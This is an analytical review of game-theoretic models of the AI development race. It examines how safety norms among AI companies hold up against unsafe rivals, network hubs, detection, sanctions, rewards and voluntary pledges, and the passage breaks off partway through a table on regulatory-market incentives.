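The published results make Conditionally Safe look somewhat better than it should. The setback risk should rise with the share of unsafe rounds, but the payoff formula that Han and colleagues use applies none to a Conditionally Safe developer that has copied an unsafe rival for nearly the whole race. By their formula, Conditionally Safe is risk-dominant over Always Unsafe in a long race at any setback risk above 0.25. If matching an unsafe rival carried its full risk, that threshold would be 0.50. The resistance threshold of 0.50 would not change, because it depends on what the deviant earns.

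Fernández Domingos and Han make this exemption an explicit rule, under which only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback. When the maximum risk is 0.9, a Conditionally Safe player earns about 16.6 on average against an Always Unsafe one, while two Always Unsafe players earn 6.8 each. The Conditionally Safe player does better because it stays half a step behind and never faces the risk. This result is hard to apply to AI, where an untested system could presumably cause an accident whether or not its developer came first.

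### How much unsafe development matching adds

The model classifies developers by strategy, so a norm can survive in the model while developers' conduct gets much worse. Suppose a sixth of a large field is Always Unsafe and the rest is Conditionally Safe. When developers race in pairs, each conditional developer meets an unsafe rival in a sixth of its races and copies it. About 31% of development is then unsafe, counting each developer's part in each race separately, compared with 17% if the conditional developers had never matched their rivals. If half the field is Always Unsafe, the figure is 75% instead of 50%.

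Conditional safety breaks down more easily in larger races. In Han and colleagues' N-developer version of the model, a Conditionally Safe developer stays safe only if everyone in its race was safe in the previous round. If a tenth of the population is unsafe, it meets at least one unsafe rival in 10% of two-way races but 34% of five-way races. If all the developers compete in a single race, one unsafe laggard makes every conditional developer unsafe from the second round onwards. They can't aim their response at the laggard alone, so they also take market share from any developer that is still taking precautions.

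The deterrent effect also weakens, because N developers now share the same market while each still pays the full cost of its own precautions. In a long race, a safe developer earns b/N − c per round, while a deviant whose rivals all match it earns (1 − p_r) × b/N. Conditionally Safe therefore resists a rare deviant only if p_r exceeds Nc/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.50 for two developers and 0.75 for three. With four, precautions cost a safe developer its entire share of the market, so matching can't deter anyone.

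Matching can even help the unsafe rival when an outside body is likely to catch unsafe developers. In a two-way long race, an unsafe developer facing a safe rival earns 2.4 × (1 − p_fo) per round before accounting for setback risk, where p_fo is the chance of detection per round. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 2 × (1 − p_fo²), because the rival may be caught and leave it the whole market. The second amount is larger when p_fo exceeds 20%. At 40%, Always Safe resists a rare deviant if the setback risk is above 0.31, while Conditionally Safe does so only if it is above 0.41. Han and colleagues also find, in their analysis of risk dominance, that Conditionally Safe does better than Always Safe against Always Unsafe when detection is weak, but worse when it is strong.

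### How conditional safety can disappear unnoticed

When every developer is Conditionally Safe, nobody has an unsafe move to copy, so everyone plays safe. An Always Safe developer in that field behaves the same way and earns the same payoff, so Always Safe can spread by chance, and nobody could tell from the developers' conduct. One Always Safe developer has a 1 in 100 chance of eventually converting everyone else in a population of 100, and a 1 in 6 chance in a population of six.

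The norm becomes vulnerable well before that. If y is the proportion of Always Safe developers in a long race, a rare unsafe developer earns (1 − p_r) × (2 + 0.4y), while the others earn 1. At a setback risk of 0.52, the unsafe developer earns more than the others once about 21% of the field is Always Safe. In a population of 100, a single Always Safe developer has roughly a 1 in 20 chance of starting a drift that reaches that proportion. At a risk of 0.55, the required proportion is 56%. Above 0.58, a lone unsafe developer has no advantage even if all the others are Always Safe, so the drift does not make the norm vulnerable to lone deviants.

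*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) calls this an indirect invasion. Defectors can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players until enough unconditional cooperators have drifted in. The paper reports that no strategy in the game is safe from every indirect invasion if players are free to invent new strategies and the game is likely to continue for long enough. This result is relevant to the long race because the race has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma between 0.50 and 0.58, the range where matching provides its extra protection.

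A norm that breaks down this way may also recover. *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found that populations went from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. The long race allows a similar cycle. At a setback risk of 0.55, unsafe developers average 0.9 per round among themselves, while Conditionally Safe developers earn 1 when they meet each other. A few Conditionally Safe developers could therefore start to rebuild the norm. In a short race, they would lose the prize to every unsafe rival.

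It is hard to say how fast the drift would go among real developers. Occasional lapses slow it down, because conditional developers, which match an unsafe rival, then earn more than Always Safe ones. A long period of good behaviour removes that advantage. Conditional safety probably also costs money, since a firm has to monitor its rivals and stay ready to speed up. Even a small cost would let Always Safe developers earn slightly more when all developers are behaving safely, and so spread faster than by chance.

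The models also assume that developers are equally likely to try any of the available strategies. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, replaced that assumption with other reasonable ones, including in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and found less cooperation. A careful firm that gradually stops watching its competitors seems more likely to become Always Safe than to start skipping its tests, so the change that allows unsafe rivals to spread may be especially easy to make.

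### Misreading what a rival is doing

In the analysis so far, every developer knows exactly what its rivals did in the previous round. Participants in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han saw this information on their screens, but an AI company has to infer a competitor's safety work from its releases, publications and leaks. It can overestimate or underestimate that work, and the two mistakes have very different consequences.

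One mistake is to overlook a real lapse. If Conditionally Safe developers overlook half of an unsafe rival's lapses, the rival averages 2.2 per round instead of 2, and the resistance threshold in a long race rises from 0.50 to 0.55. If they overlook every lapse, they behave like Always Safe developers, and the threshold is 0.58.

False alarms do far more harm. Suppose that each of two Conditionally Safe developers has a 1% chance per round of mistaking a safe rival for an unsafe one, but never misses a real lapse. On average, both stay safe for about 50 rounds. Then one wrongly believes the other has skipped its tests and skips its own. The other copies this in the next round, while the first returns to safety, and they keep alternating. After roughly another 100 rounds, a second false alarm leaves both unsafe at once. From then on each sees an unsafe rival and copies it, so neither ever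 returns to safety, even though no laggard was involved. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* identifies the same weakness in tit-for-tat, where a single mistaken defection sets off retaliation.

Developers can remedy this by letting some apparent lapses pass. If each developer ignores one in ten, the proportion of unsafe rounds settles at about 9%, which is the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and forgiveness rates (0.01/0.11). This weakens deterrence only slightly, raising the resistance threshold from 0.50 to about 0.51. A little forgiveness therefore seems well worthwhile here, although a leader in a short race may not have time for it.

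Imitation may not correct the problem by itself. If developers make both kinds of mistake equally often, each is eventually unsafe in half its rounds, however rare the mistakes are. At a setback risk of 0.55, they would average 1.09 per round, slightly more than the 1 they would earn by always being safe, because they save half the cost of precautions and run only half the risk. Developers who judged the norm by their own earnings would see no reason to repair it, and those earnings don't include harm to anyone else.

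### A leader with a head start

A leader with a real lead has more options than a developer that starts level. The following example is only an illustration, which uses the speeds of the race game but comes from no published model. A laggard has 90 steps to go and skips all its tests. At 1.5 steps per round, it finishes in 60 rounds. The leader needs enough unsafe rounds to get there at the same time, and each one gains it half a step:

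| Leader's head start | Steps left for the leader | Unsafe rounds needed, out of 60 | Leader's own setback risk, if p_r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 65 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 75 | 30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 85 | 50 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 0.70 |

These figures give a tie. A leader with any of the head starts in the table can win outright with one more unsafe round, but a developer with no lead can at best tie, even if it fully matches its rival from the start. A leader just over 30 steps ahead wins without any unsafe rounds.

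Conditionally Safe leads a developer in this position to take more risk than it needs to, because the developer copies its rival's conduct when it only needs to stay ahead. With a lead of 15 steps, it would skip its tests in all but the first of about 50 rounds, although skipping them in 30 of 60 rounds would have been enough. With a lead of 30 steps, it would skip them for nearly the whole race, although it could stay ahead without skipping any.

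A lead also gives the leader time to check whether the laggard is skipping tests. The leader with a 15-step lead can stay safe for the first 30 rounds, when the laggard catches up at 45 steps. If the leader then skips its own tests for the remaining 30 rounds, the two finish together. Each further round it delays puts it another half step behind, and it cannot make up the difference.

Whether the leader should match an unsafe rival depends on what happens to the prize when an unsafe winner fails. If the prize disappears, staying safe earns the leader nothing, so it has good reason to match the rival. If the surviving rival collects the prize, the leader could stay safe and hope that the laggard fails. At a setback risk of 0.7, staying safe would then give it a 70% chance of the prize, compared with about 64% if it skipped tests in 31 rounds and won outright. With a 15-step lead, the leader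 does better by staying safe at any setback risk above about 0.67.

Matching also changes the laggard's incentive. If the laggard is certain that the leader will do whatever is needed to win, it can't get the prize by cutting corners, so only its market income is left, as in a long race. The laggard then prefers to be safe at any setback risk above 0.58 if the leader can stay safe throughout, or above about 0.55 if the leader has to be unsafe half the time. Without the threat of matching, a laggard within reach of the leader would cut corners at almost any risk.

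But this deterrence works only if the laggard is nearly certain that the leader will respond, because the prize is so large. With a prize of 10,000 and a setback risk of 0.7, the laggard earns 1 per round by staying safe. Cutting corners earns it only 0.66 from the market, but even a 1% chance that the leader fails to respond adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.16. If a surviving rival inherits the prize, matching gives the laggard another reason to cut corners. By matching, the leader with a 15-step lead takes on a setback risk of about 0.36, and if it fails while the laggard survives, the laggard wins.

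## How unequal influence among developers changes the outcome

In the models so far, every developer races all the others and can copy any of them, but real developers compete with some firms and ignore others. If a small company skips its tests, perhaps one competitor notices, whereas hundreds of firms might copy a famous company that did the same. Cimpeanu and colleagues explore this with a network version of the race game, where developers race and copy only their neighbours.

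### The networks and the simulations

The simplest structure in the study is a square lattice, a 32 by 32 grid in which each developer has four neighbours. The lattice changes which developers interact, but they all have the same number of rivals, so none is more influential than another.

Links are distributed very unequally in scale-free networks. These networks grow one developer at a time, and each newcomer links to two existing developers, usually ones that already have many links. Developers with twice as many links are about one eighth as common. In a network of 1,000 developers with an average of four links, the standard formula gives about half of them only two links, while the largest hub has about 60 to 100. Cimpeanu and colleagues also use a version in which each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends. This creates many triangles,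 so a developer's rivals are often each other's rivals too, a property called clustering.

Each developer starts as Always Safe or Always Unsafe at random. From time to time, it compares its payoff with a random neighbour's and uses the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that neighbour's strategy. With β at 1, chance has little effect on this decision, because a developer has a 99.995% probability of copying a neighbour whose payoff is 10 higher, and payoffs in a short race often differ by hundreds.

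The short race lasts 100 rounds and the long one a million. The speed of unsafe development, s, ranges from 1 to 5, and both the setback risk (p_r) and the chance of detection (p_fo) range from 0 to 1. The fully connected network has 100 developers, the lattice 1,024 and the scale-free networks 1,000. Cimpeanu and colleagues average 25 runs of up to ten million steps for each combination of network and settings. The runs begin with a roughly even mix of safe and unsafe developers, so they show which conduct prevails from that starting point and are only indirect evidence on whether a small minority could break an established norm.

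### Where the network matters

Results on lattices barely differ from those in a fully connected field. The main exception is just below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.78, where some safe conduct survives only on the lattice. *AI Development Race Can Be Mediated on Heterogeneous Networks* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, describes a few odd runs at a setback risk of 0.74 in which a lattice with nearly uniform conduct drifted very slowly to the opposite. Giving each developer eight neighbours instead of four made almost no difference.

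Scale-free networks reduced unsafe conduct in most short-race settings, and clustering strengthened the effect. The improvement was mainly in the dilemma zone. Clustering clearly helped at setback risks of 0.5 and 0.65, but the network did little to improve safety at the low end of the zone.

In long races, scale-free networks had roughly the opposite effect. They increased unsafe conduct at low setback risks, where such conduct raises developers' average earnings, and occasionally at higher risks, where it lowers those earnings. (One caption in the paper describes a reduction in both short and long races, which is hard to reconcile with the text.) Cimpeanu and colleagues are therefore partly counting extra risk-taking as a benefit when they conclude that unequal networks lessen the need for regulation.

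### Why a hub's conduct spreads

The payoffs suggest how this works. Take a short race with a setback risk of 0.6, and ignore the small market income. Two safe developers earn 50 each per round. An unsafe developer earns 60 against a safe one, which gets nothing, and two unsafe developers earn 30 each. The table shows what a hub with 40 links earns in total over all its races:

| | Safe hub | Unsafe hub |
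|---|---|---|
| Half its neighbours are unsafe | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| All its neighbours have copied it | 2,000 | 1,200 |

An ordinary developer with four links can earn at most 240, far less than the hub earns. It therefore copies the hub whenever it compares itself with the hub, whether the hub is safe or unsafe. For the same reason, the hub almost never copies an ordinary neighbour.

An unsafe hub earns well while it has safe rivals to beat, but it loses that advantage as they copy it. A safe hub earns more as its neighbours become safe. If a safe hub and an unsafe hub of the same size then compare earnings, the unsafe one switches to safety.

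Once the neighbours have followed their hubs, the safe hub does better than the unsafe one at any setback risk above the welfare threshold of 0.33. Competition between hubs therefore tends to favour whatever conduct yields the most when everyone adopts it. This is only a tendency, because real neighbourhoods are mixed and the safe hub's advantage is tiny near 0.33. That tiny advantage fits the weak results at the low end of the dilemma zone.

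*From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* (Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos, 2012) found a related pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperators and defectors tended to coexist on networks where everyone had a similar number of links, while unequal networks pushed the population towards one or the other. On an unequal network, a safety norm might therefore hold until the share of unsafe developers reaches a tipping point, even at setback risks where a single unsafe developer is enough to undo it in a fully connected field.

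The largest hub also seldom has a more successful neighbour to copy, so it may keep the conduct it was randomly assigned at the start and lead much of the network to adopt it. This probably explains some of the large variation between runs that Cimpeanu and colleagues report in the earlier version.

### Fixing the conduct of a few developers

To test the influence of well-connected developers, Cimpeanu and colleagues made some of them always act safely, much like the committed minorities in laboratory studies of social conventions. They started with the best-connected developer and worked down through the top 10%.

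In the short race with a setback risk of 0.5, safety rose sharply as the hubs became permanently safe, rose less as the next best-connected developers followed, and then levelled off. When the researchers converted the same best-connected 10% in reverse order, with the hubs last, the sharp initial rise disappeared. This suggests that a developer's links matter more than the number of committed developers. However, the comparison didn't include any poorly connected developers, since even the least connected of this 10% has more links than most developers.

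The most striking result comes from the long race. Making only the largest hub permanently safe, which is one developer in a thousand, turned the whole population safe in most runs. But the settings made this fairly easy. Unsafe developers had a 60% chance of detection in every round, and at a setback risk of 0.1 the payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
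| Safe | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Unsafe | 0.86 | 1.15 |

Safe conduct earns more than unsafe conduct against both safe and unsafe rivals, so a fully connected field would likely become safe even without committed developers. Unsafe conduct can persist on the network because an unsafe hub with unsafe followers earns 1.15 per link, while a safe hub with safe followers earns 1. The permanently safe hub therefore had to overcome other hubs, but ordinary developers already had good reason to follow it.

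The short-race evidence also does not fully support the paper's main claim that making a very small, well-connected minority safe eases the race in nearly all cases. In the earlier version by Cimpeanu and colleagues, making a random tenth of the hubs permanently safe had very little effect. A network of this kind has roughly ten hubs by the study's definition, so a tenth of them is probably one developer. Even raising that developer's payoff by ten million, so that its neighbours always copied it, helped only slightly. According to the published paper, the effect fails when there are too few committed developers. Easing a short race seems to require several safe hubs.

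Cimpeanu and colleagues tested permanently *unsafe* developers only in a fully connected field, not at a hub or at the edge of a network. At risks where safe conduct would otherwise win, making 10% of the population permanently unsafe had no apparent effect. This is roughly what the thresholds for a fully connected field would predict, because at those risks unsafe conduct does better than safe conduct only once more than half the field adopts it.

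### An unsafe minority at the edge or at a hub

One can infer from the payoffs what would happen if every developer on a scale-free network were safe, the race were short and the setback risk were 0.6. That risk is low enough for unsafe conduct to spread from a single developer in a fully connected field.

If a developer with two links stops testing, it earns 120. A neighbour with four links still earns 150 from its other three races, and a hub with 40 links earns 1,950, so neither copies it. The unsafe developer would return to safety after comparing itself with either. A neighbour with only two or three links might copy it, and a small group of unsafe developers could form, but they would tend to return to safety after comparing themselves with the hub.

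If the hub with 40 links stops testing instead, its total rises from 2,000 to 2,400, and its small neighbours start to copy it. Once sixteen of them have copied it, it earns less than a safe hub of the same size would. The other hub may well not have compared itself with it by then, because a developer with 40 links picks any given neighbour in only one of 40 comparisons, while a developer with four links does so in one of four. When the still-safe hub does make the comparison, it is likely to have the higher total, unless too many of its own neighbours have become unsafe in the meantime.

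A very high setback risk doesn't prevent the initial damage. At a risk of 0.9, the hub's total earnings fall from 2,000 to 600 when it abandons its precautions. Its neighbours with four links still copy it, because they earn only about 150 and the hub's size keeps its total above theirs.

A developer's position in the network matters even when earnings have little influence on copying. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Heterogeneous Graph*, found that under this condition a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population if it has more neighbours. The copying rule in the race game gives an idea of how large the difference could be for an unsafe developer. If earnings had no influence, its chance of taking over would be proportional to its number of links. In a network of 1,000 developers with an average of four links each, an unsafe developer with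 60 links would have a 1.5% chance, and one with two links would have a 0.05% chance.

In this model, a laggard with few links is unlikely to overturn a norm, even if it never takes precautions. It would be much more dangerous if it had many links.

### Being ahead and being influential

A hub in the model has more rivals and imitators than other developers, but its technology is no better, it starts every race level with its rivals, and it loses to any unsafe rival while it stays safe. The model therefore doesn't support treating the hubs as the leading AI companies and the edge as the laggards. A company with the most capable system could be secretive and have few imitators, while a company well behind in capability could be a hub because hundreds of start-ups build on its free models.

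The model also uses the same links for competition and imitation. A start-up may copy a large laboratory's testing practices without competing with it, and two laboratories may compete fiercely while knowing little about each other's tests. If the links differ, a developer with many competitors won't necessarily have many imitators.

A more serious problem is that summing payoffs favours hubs simply because they have more neighbours. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, scale-free networks behaved much like the other structures, with only slight improvements in the short-race dilemma zone. Participation costs can have a similar effect. *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation* reports that the benefit of unequal networks depends on these costs being low.

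Summing payoffs across links makes some sense in a long race, where a company might sell different products in many markets, but much less in a short race for one dominant AI system. In the model, a hub with 40 links can win 40 separate prizes, though a short race presumably has only one. The finding most favourable to safety therefore comes from the short race, where its central assumption, that payoffs can be summed, is hardest to defend.

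The treatment of costs could have the opposite effect. In the model, a safe developer pays for precautions in every race, but a real company can test a system once and use it against all its competitors. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compared these two arrangements in a game about contributing to a common good, and cooperation did far better when cooperators spread one fixed cost over all their contests. In a long race without detection, a safe hub with 40 safe neighbours earns 40 per round if it pays for each race separately, but 79 if it pays only once. An equivalent unsafe hub earns 80 before accounting for setbacks, so even a small risk of setbacks would put the safe hub ahead.

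If six frontier developers all compete with one another, each has five rivals and none is a hub, so the results for a fully connected field apply again.

Suppose instead that one of the six developers is a hub and the others compete only with it. At a setback risk of 0.6 in a short race, a lone unsafe developer among the other five earns 60 while the safe hub earns 200, so the unsafe developer copies the hub and becomes safe. The hub would earn less than its unsafe competitors only if at least four of the five were unsafe. But if the hub abandons its precautions, it earns 300 and the others earn nothing, so they all copy it and no safe developer is left to copy. The same would happen at much higher setback risks. In a large network, other hubs may correct an unsafe one, but a field this small might not have a second hub.

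### Evidence from other network studies

No study since 2022 appears to have repeated the race game on a network. The closest study is *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), which models AI-assisted attacks and defences and finds that population structure strongly affects which strategies persist. This supports the general idea, but its attackers and defenders have different aims from rival developers.

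Research on other games gives some reason to doubt that more inequality always helps. Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) found in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* that cooperation in large networks needs some inequality but does best with a moderate amount. Kleineberg (2017) found in *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* that tightly knit clusters of cooperators can sustain cooperation better than hubs, and that inequality sometimes hinders cooperation. Clustering also helped in the race game, so a group of careful developers that mostly deal with one another might protect a norm without a hub.

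These effects may be weaker when several firms race at once. *Fixation dynamics on hypergraphs* (2023) studied populations in which more than two individuals interact at the same time. Under the study's conditions, most ordinary networks increase the stronger type's advantage, but the group structures it examined reduced that advantage and made the outcome depend more on chance.

The outcome also depends on what developers know about one another. In *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information*, cooperation became easier to sustain when individuals compared themselves with more neighbours, if they also considered their own results. When they ignored their own results, comparing themselves with more neighbours made no difference.

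The most direct challenge comes from experiments with people. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) analyses an experiment in which participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation fell from about 60% to about 35% on a lattice of 625 people, and did the same on a network where some people had many more neighbours than others.

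*Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) offers an explanation. Some participants mostly cooperated, some mostly defected, and others responded to both their neighbours' recent choices and their own. When the researchers simulated this mix of behaviours, instead of the usual players who imitate successful neighbours, network structure neither helped nor harmed cooperation. Companies may well imitate success more than these participants did. If they don't, a reckless hub's behaviour would spread less than the race model implies, and a careful hub would offer less protection.

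## Sanctions, pledges and detection as barriers to unsafe minorities

In a short race without institutions, a safety norm withstands a lone unsafe developer only if the setback risk is above about 0.67. Regulators, rivals and customers can lower that threshold by making unsafe conduct less profitable, for instance by taking away an unsafe developer's income, slowing it down or holding it to an agreement. In a short race, these measures help little unless they affect who wins the prize.

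### Detection

The race game already contains a simple regulator, which catches an unsafe developer in any round with probability p_fo. A lone unsafe developer in a safe field earns, per round,

(1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)]

while its safe rivals earn B/(2W) + b/2 − c. Detection reduces only the second term in the square brackets, the market income, and leaves the prize untouched.

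With the payoffs that Han and colleagues use (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000), an Always Safe field resists a lone unsafe developer when the setback risk is above the following thresholds.

| Rounds in the race | No detection | 25% per round | 50% per round | Certain detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.665 | 0.664 | 0.663 | 0.660 |
| 1,000 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.630 | 0.600 |
| 10,000 | 0.615 | 0.545 | 0.444 | 0 |
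| 1,000,000 | 0.584 | 0.446 | 0.173 | 0 |

Even a regulator that catches every unsafe round barely changes the threshold in the shortest race. In the longest race, a detection chance of about 58% protects the norm even if skipping tests carries no risk of a setback.

Detection has a second benefit in a long race, because a safe developer gets the whole market whenever the regulator catches its rival. At a detection chance of 50%, a safe developer earns 1.8 per round against an unsafe rival and 1 against a safe one. Each additional unsafe developer therefore makes safety more attractive, so a safety norm that resists one unsafe developer has no critical share of them above which it collapses.

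Han and colleagues also tried a longer penalty, in which a caught developer loses its market income for many later rounds as well. In a long race, this has the same effect as guaranteed detection, presumably because even a weak regulator will eventually catch a persistent offender. In a short race, it changes nothing, since the offender can still win the prize.

The obvious remedy is to make a developer forfeit the prize if it is caught being unsafe. If a regulator has a 2% chance per round of catching an unsafe developer, it will catch that developer in about 74% of 67-round races. Under the same payoffs, this chance of forfeiture would deter a developer that starts level with its rivals, even with no risk of a setback.

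A laggard that can win only by skipping tests is harder to deter. At a setback risk of 0.7, a 1% chance of reaching the finish undetected is enough to make the gamble worthwhile, as is a 1% chance that the leader fails to match it. To deter the laggard, the regulator would need about an 8% chance of catching it in each round, which would leave it less than a 0.4% chance of escaping detection throughout. That detection rate is still fairly modest, but the calculation assumes that the regulator has an independent chance of catching the laggard in each round. A developer that has found a reliable way to hide its shortcuts could escape detection every time.

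### Sanctions by rivals

Developers might also punish one another. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* adds a strategy that always plays safe and slows a rival down after the rival plays unsafe. The punisher might report misconduct to the authorities or the media, or refuse to collaborate. Punishing takes effort, so the punisher loses speed too. If the punisher loses s_α and the unsafe rival loses s_β, their speeds become 1 − s_α and s − s_β from the next round.

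The next table shows what a lone unsafe developer faces when all the others are punishers, in a 100-step race with s = 1.5. It omits the small market income. The last column gives payoffs per race instead of per round.

| Punisher loses | Unsafe rival loses | Who wins | Rounds needed | Norm resists above | Same, counted per race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Unsafe rival | 67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
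| 0.5 | 0.5 | Unsafe rival | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | Unsafe rival | 198 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1 | Punisher | 142 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle two rows, the sanction slows both sides equally and the unsafe developer still wins. The sanction delays the prize, which deters developers only if they care about what they earn per round. In the last row, the punisher ends up faster than its rival and wins the prize, so the norm holds at any setback risk and under either way of counting.

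The study itself looks at risk dominance. With equal losses smaller than s, its payoffs make punishers risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − 1 / (s + 2W/r)

where r is the number of rounds that the sanctioned race lasts. Without sanctions, r is W/s, and the formula gives the usual threshold of 0.78. If each side loses 1, the threshold falls to 0.60. If each loses s or more, neither can finish, and the threshold reaches 0.33, which is also the welfare threshold. The study concludes that strong punishment can improve safety even when it costs the punisher as much as the punished. In most models of cooperation, by contrast, punishment has to be cheap relative to the harm it does.

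Sanctions require some developer to slow itself down to punish another, though. Always Safe developers never punish, and they can replace punishers by chance while everyone behaves well, just as they can replace Conditionally Safe developers. The model also assumes that a punisher loses speed only against the rival it punishes. If six developers were all competing for one prize, a leader that slowed itself to punish a laggard would fall behind the other leaders, so each would prefer that another did the punishing.

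Sanctions that reduce speed work better against a laggard than fines do, because all it has to lose is its chance of overtaking. A leader with a head start can also use a smaller sanction. If punishing a rival slows the leader by 0.1, the leader must slow a level rival by just over 0.6 to beat it, but a laggard 20 steps behind by only about 0.38. This requires the laggard to depend on the leader in some way. Refusing to collaborate does little to a developer with its own staff, chips and funding, and the leader then slows only itself.

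### Rewards

The same study considers a strategy that rewards safe rivals, for example by sharing knowledge or staff. The rewarder loses s_α in speed and the safe rival gains s_β. Rewarders are risk-dominant over Always Unsafe when

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α) / (3s)

so rewards help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. A net gain of 0.5 would lower the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67.

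Rewarders are rare in the simulations, however, because an Always Safe developer accepts their help, gives none and beats them to the prize. They mainly help an unsafe field recover. They convert it more easily than Always Safe developers could, and Always Safe developers then replace them. When the population also includes punishers, the punishers displace the rewarders too, because they collect rewards without giving any.

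Rewards could give a laggard a reason to stay safe, but a leader may not want to offer enough. Suppose a leader is 20 steps ahead in a 100-step race and gives up 0.1 in speed to raise a safe laggard's speed to 1.1. The leader finishes after about 89 rounds and the laggard after 91, so the laggard still gets none of the prize. A slightly larger reward would let the laggard win the prize instead of the leader.

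### When sanctions suppress useful speed

Effective punishment that burdens the punisher little defeats unsafe developers at every setback risk, even a low one. It therefore keeps developers safe in the innovation zone, where they would earn more on average by skipping their tests. The modellers call this over-regulation. Rewards don't have this effect in the simulations. The study suggests rewards when the risk is unknown, and sanctions when it is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medical products.

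The same problem arises with detection in long races. At a setback risk of 0.2, unmonitored unsafe developers average 1.6 per round and safe ones 1, but a 50% chance of detection is enough to sustain the safety norm. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring there.

The models may overstate this problem, because their measure of welfare leaves out harm to the public and because the innovation zone in a short race disappears when one counts payoffs per race. Regulators still face a difficulty, since they may have to choose a sanction before anyone knows how dangerous the technology is.

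### Voluntary pledges

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose a way around this difficulty. Before a race, two developers can agree to play safe throughout, and the agreement stands only if both sign. A developer that signs and then breaks its word faces a sanction, while one that refuses to sign can take risks without punishment. The study compares five strategies:

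| Strategy | Signs the pledge? | Conduct if both sign | Conduct if there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledger | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe, and punishes a breach | Unsafe |
| Cheater | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Refuser | No | – | Unsafe |
| Safe refuser | No | – | Safe |

(These names are plainer than the study's own labels.)

In simulations of a short race, refusers dominate when the setback risk is low, enforcers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and safe refusers at higher risks. Developers thus mostly take risks where doing so raises their average payoff and stay safe where it doesn't. Sanctions without pledges do worse, because they cause over-regulation when punishment is effective and harms the punisher little, and they leave much of the dilemma zone unsafe when it harms the punisher a lot.

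The last column of the table shows why pledges do so well. When a refuser meets an enforcer, they make no agreement, so both are unsafe from the first round and they tie. In units of the prize per round, the refuser earns q/2, where q is (1 − p_r) × s, and enforcers earn 1/2 from one another. Ignoring the small cost of pledging, the refuser does better only if q is above 1, which requires a setback risk below 0.33. This is the same as the welfare threshold, so a lone refuser can spread its strategy only where developers as a group would gain from taking risks.

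The pledge fixes the weakness of matching in a short race, where a Conditionally Safe developer responds one round late and loses the prize. An enforcer responds without delay because it knows from the refusal how the other developer will act. If enforcers stayed safe against refusers instead, a refuser would take the whole prize, and the resistance threshold would return to 0.67.

This protection increases the share of development that is unsafe. Suppose that five enforcers and one refuser all race one another once. The refuser is unsafe in all five of its races, and each enforcer is unsafe in one of its five, so a third of all development is unsafe. If the enforcers had stayed safe, it would have been a sixth.

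Pledges need enforcement because of cheaters. Against pledgers who never punish, a cheater earns q, just as an unsafe developer does when there are no pledges. The resistance threshold is therefore still 0.67, so an unenforced pledge does not make the norm more resistant in this model. Even with enforcement, cheaters appear in the simulations when punishment slows the enforcer as much as it slows the cheater.

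Pledgers can also replace enforcers by chance while nobody is cheating, which then allows cheaters to spread. An outside institution avoids this problem because it punishes breaches whether or not rivals would, and no developer has to slow itself down. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues find that pledges have similar benefits under this arrangement. They expect the institution would have to be international because the developers are.

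A laggard that refuses the pledge faces leaders who drop their precautions immediately. Because they start ahead, it can't win the race and earns only its market income, so it would do better to stay safe at any setback risk above 0.50. Signing and then cheating may be more tempting, because leaders that trust the agreement begin by playing safe, which gives the laggard its best chance to catch up. Only a sanction that makes the laggard lose the race will deter it from cheating.

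If a laggard stays outside the agreement, the institution has no power over it. This is deliberate, because the freedom to refuse prevents over-regulation, but it means signatories can respond to a reckless outsider only by becoming reckless too. The study models agreements between two developers and leaves larger ones to future work. If an agreement among six leading developers required all of them to sign, one refusal would cancel it for everyone.

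### Paying someone to look

All these institutions need someone to detect unsafe conduct, and whoever does so needs a reason to keep looking. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a proposal for regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire a licensed private regulator to check that they meet them. In the model, a strict regulator pays a cost of 1 and catches unsafe companies with probability 0.6, while a lax one pays nothing and catches none. A caught company has to slow down to half the safe speed, so detection affects the prize it can expect.

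Companies see which kind of regulator they have before deciding how to behave. Besides Always Safe and Always Unsafe, they can use a strategy that is safe only under a strict regulator. The government can pay regulators in two ways. A bounty rewards them for each unsafe company they catch. A "vigilant" incentive pays them by default, but the government takes the money back if they miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn:

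| Companies' strategy | Bounty, strict | Bounty, lax | Vigilant, strict | Vigilant, lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
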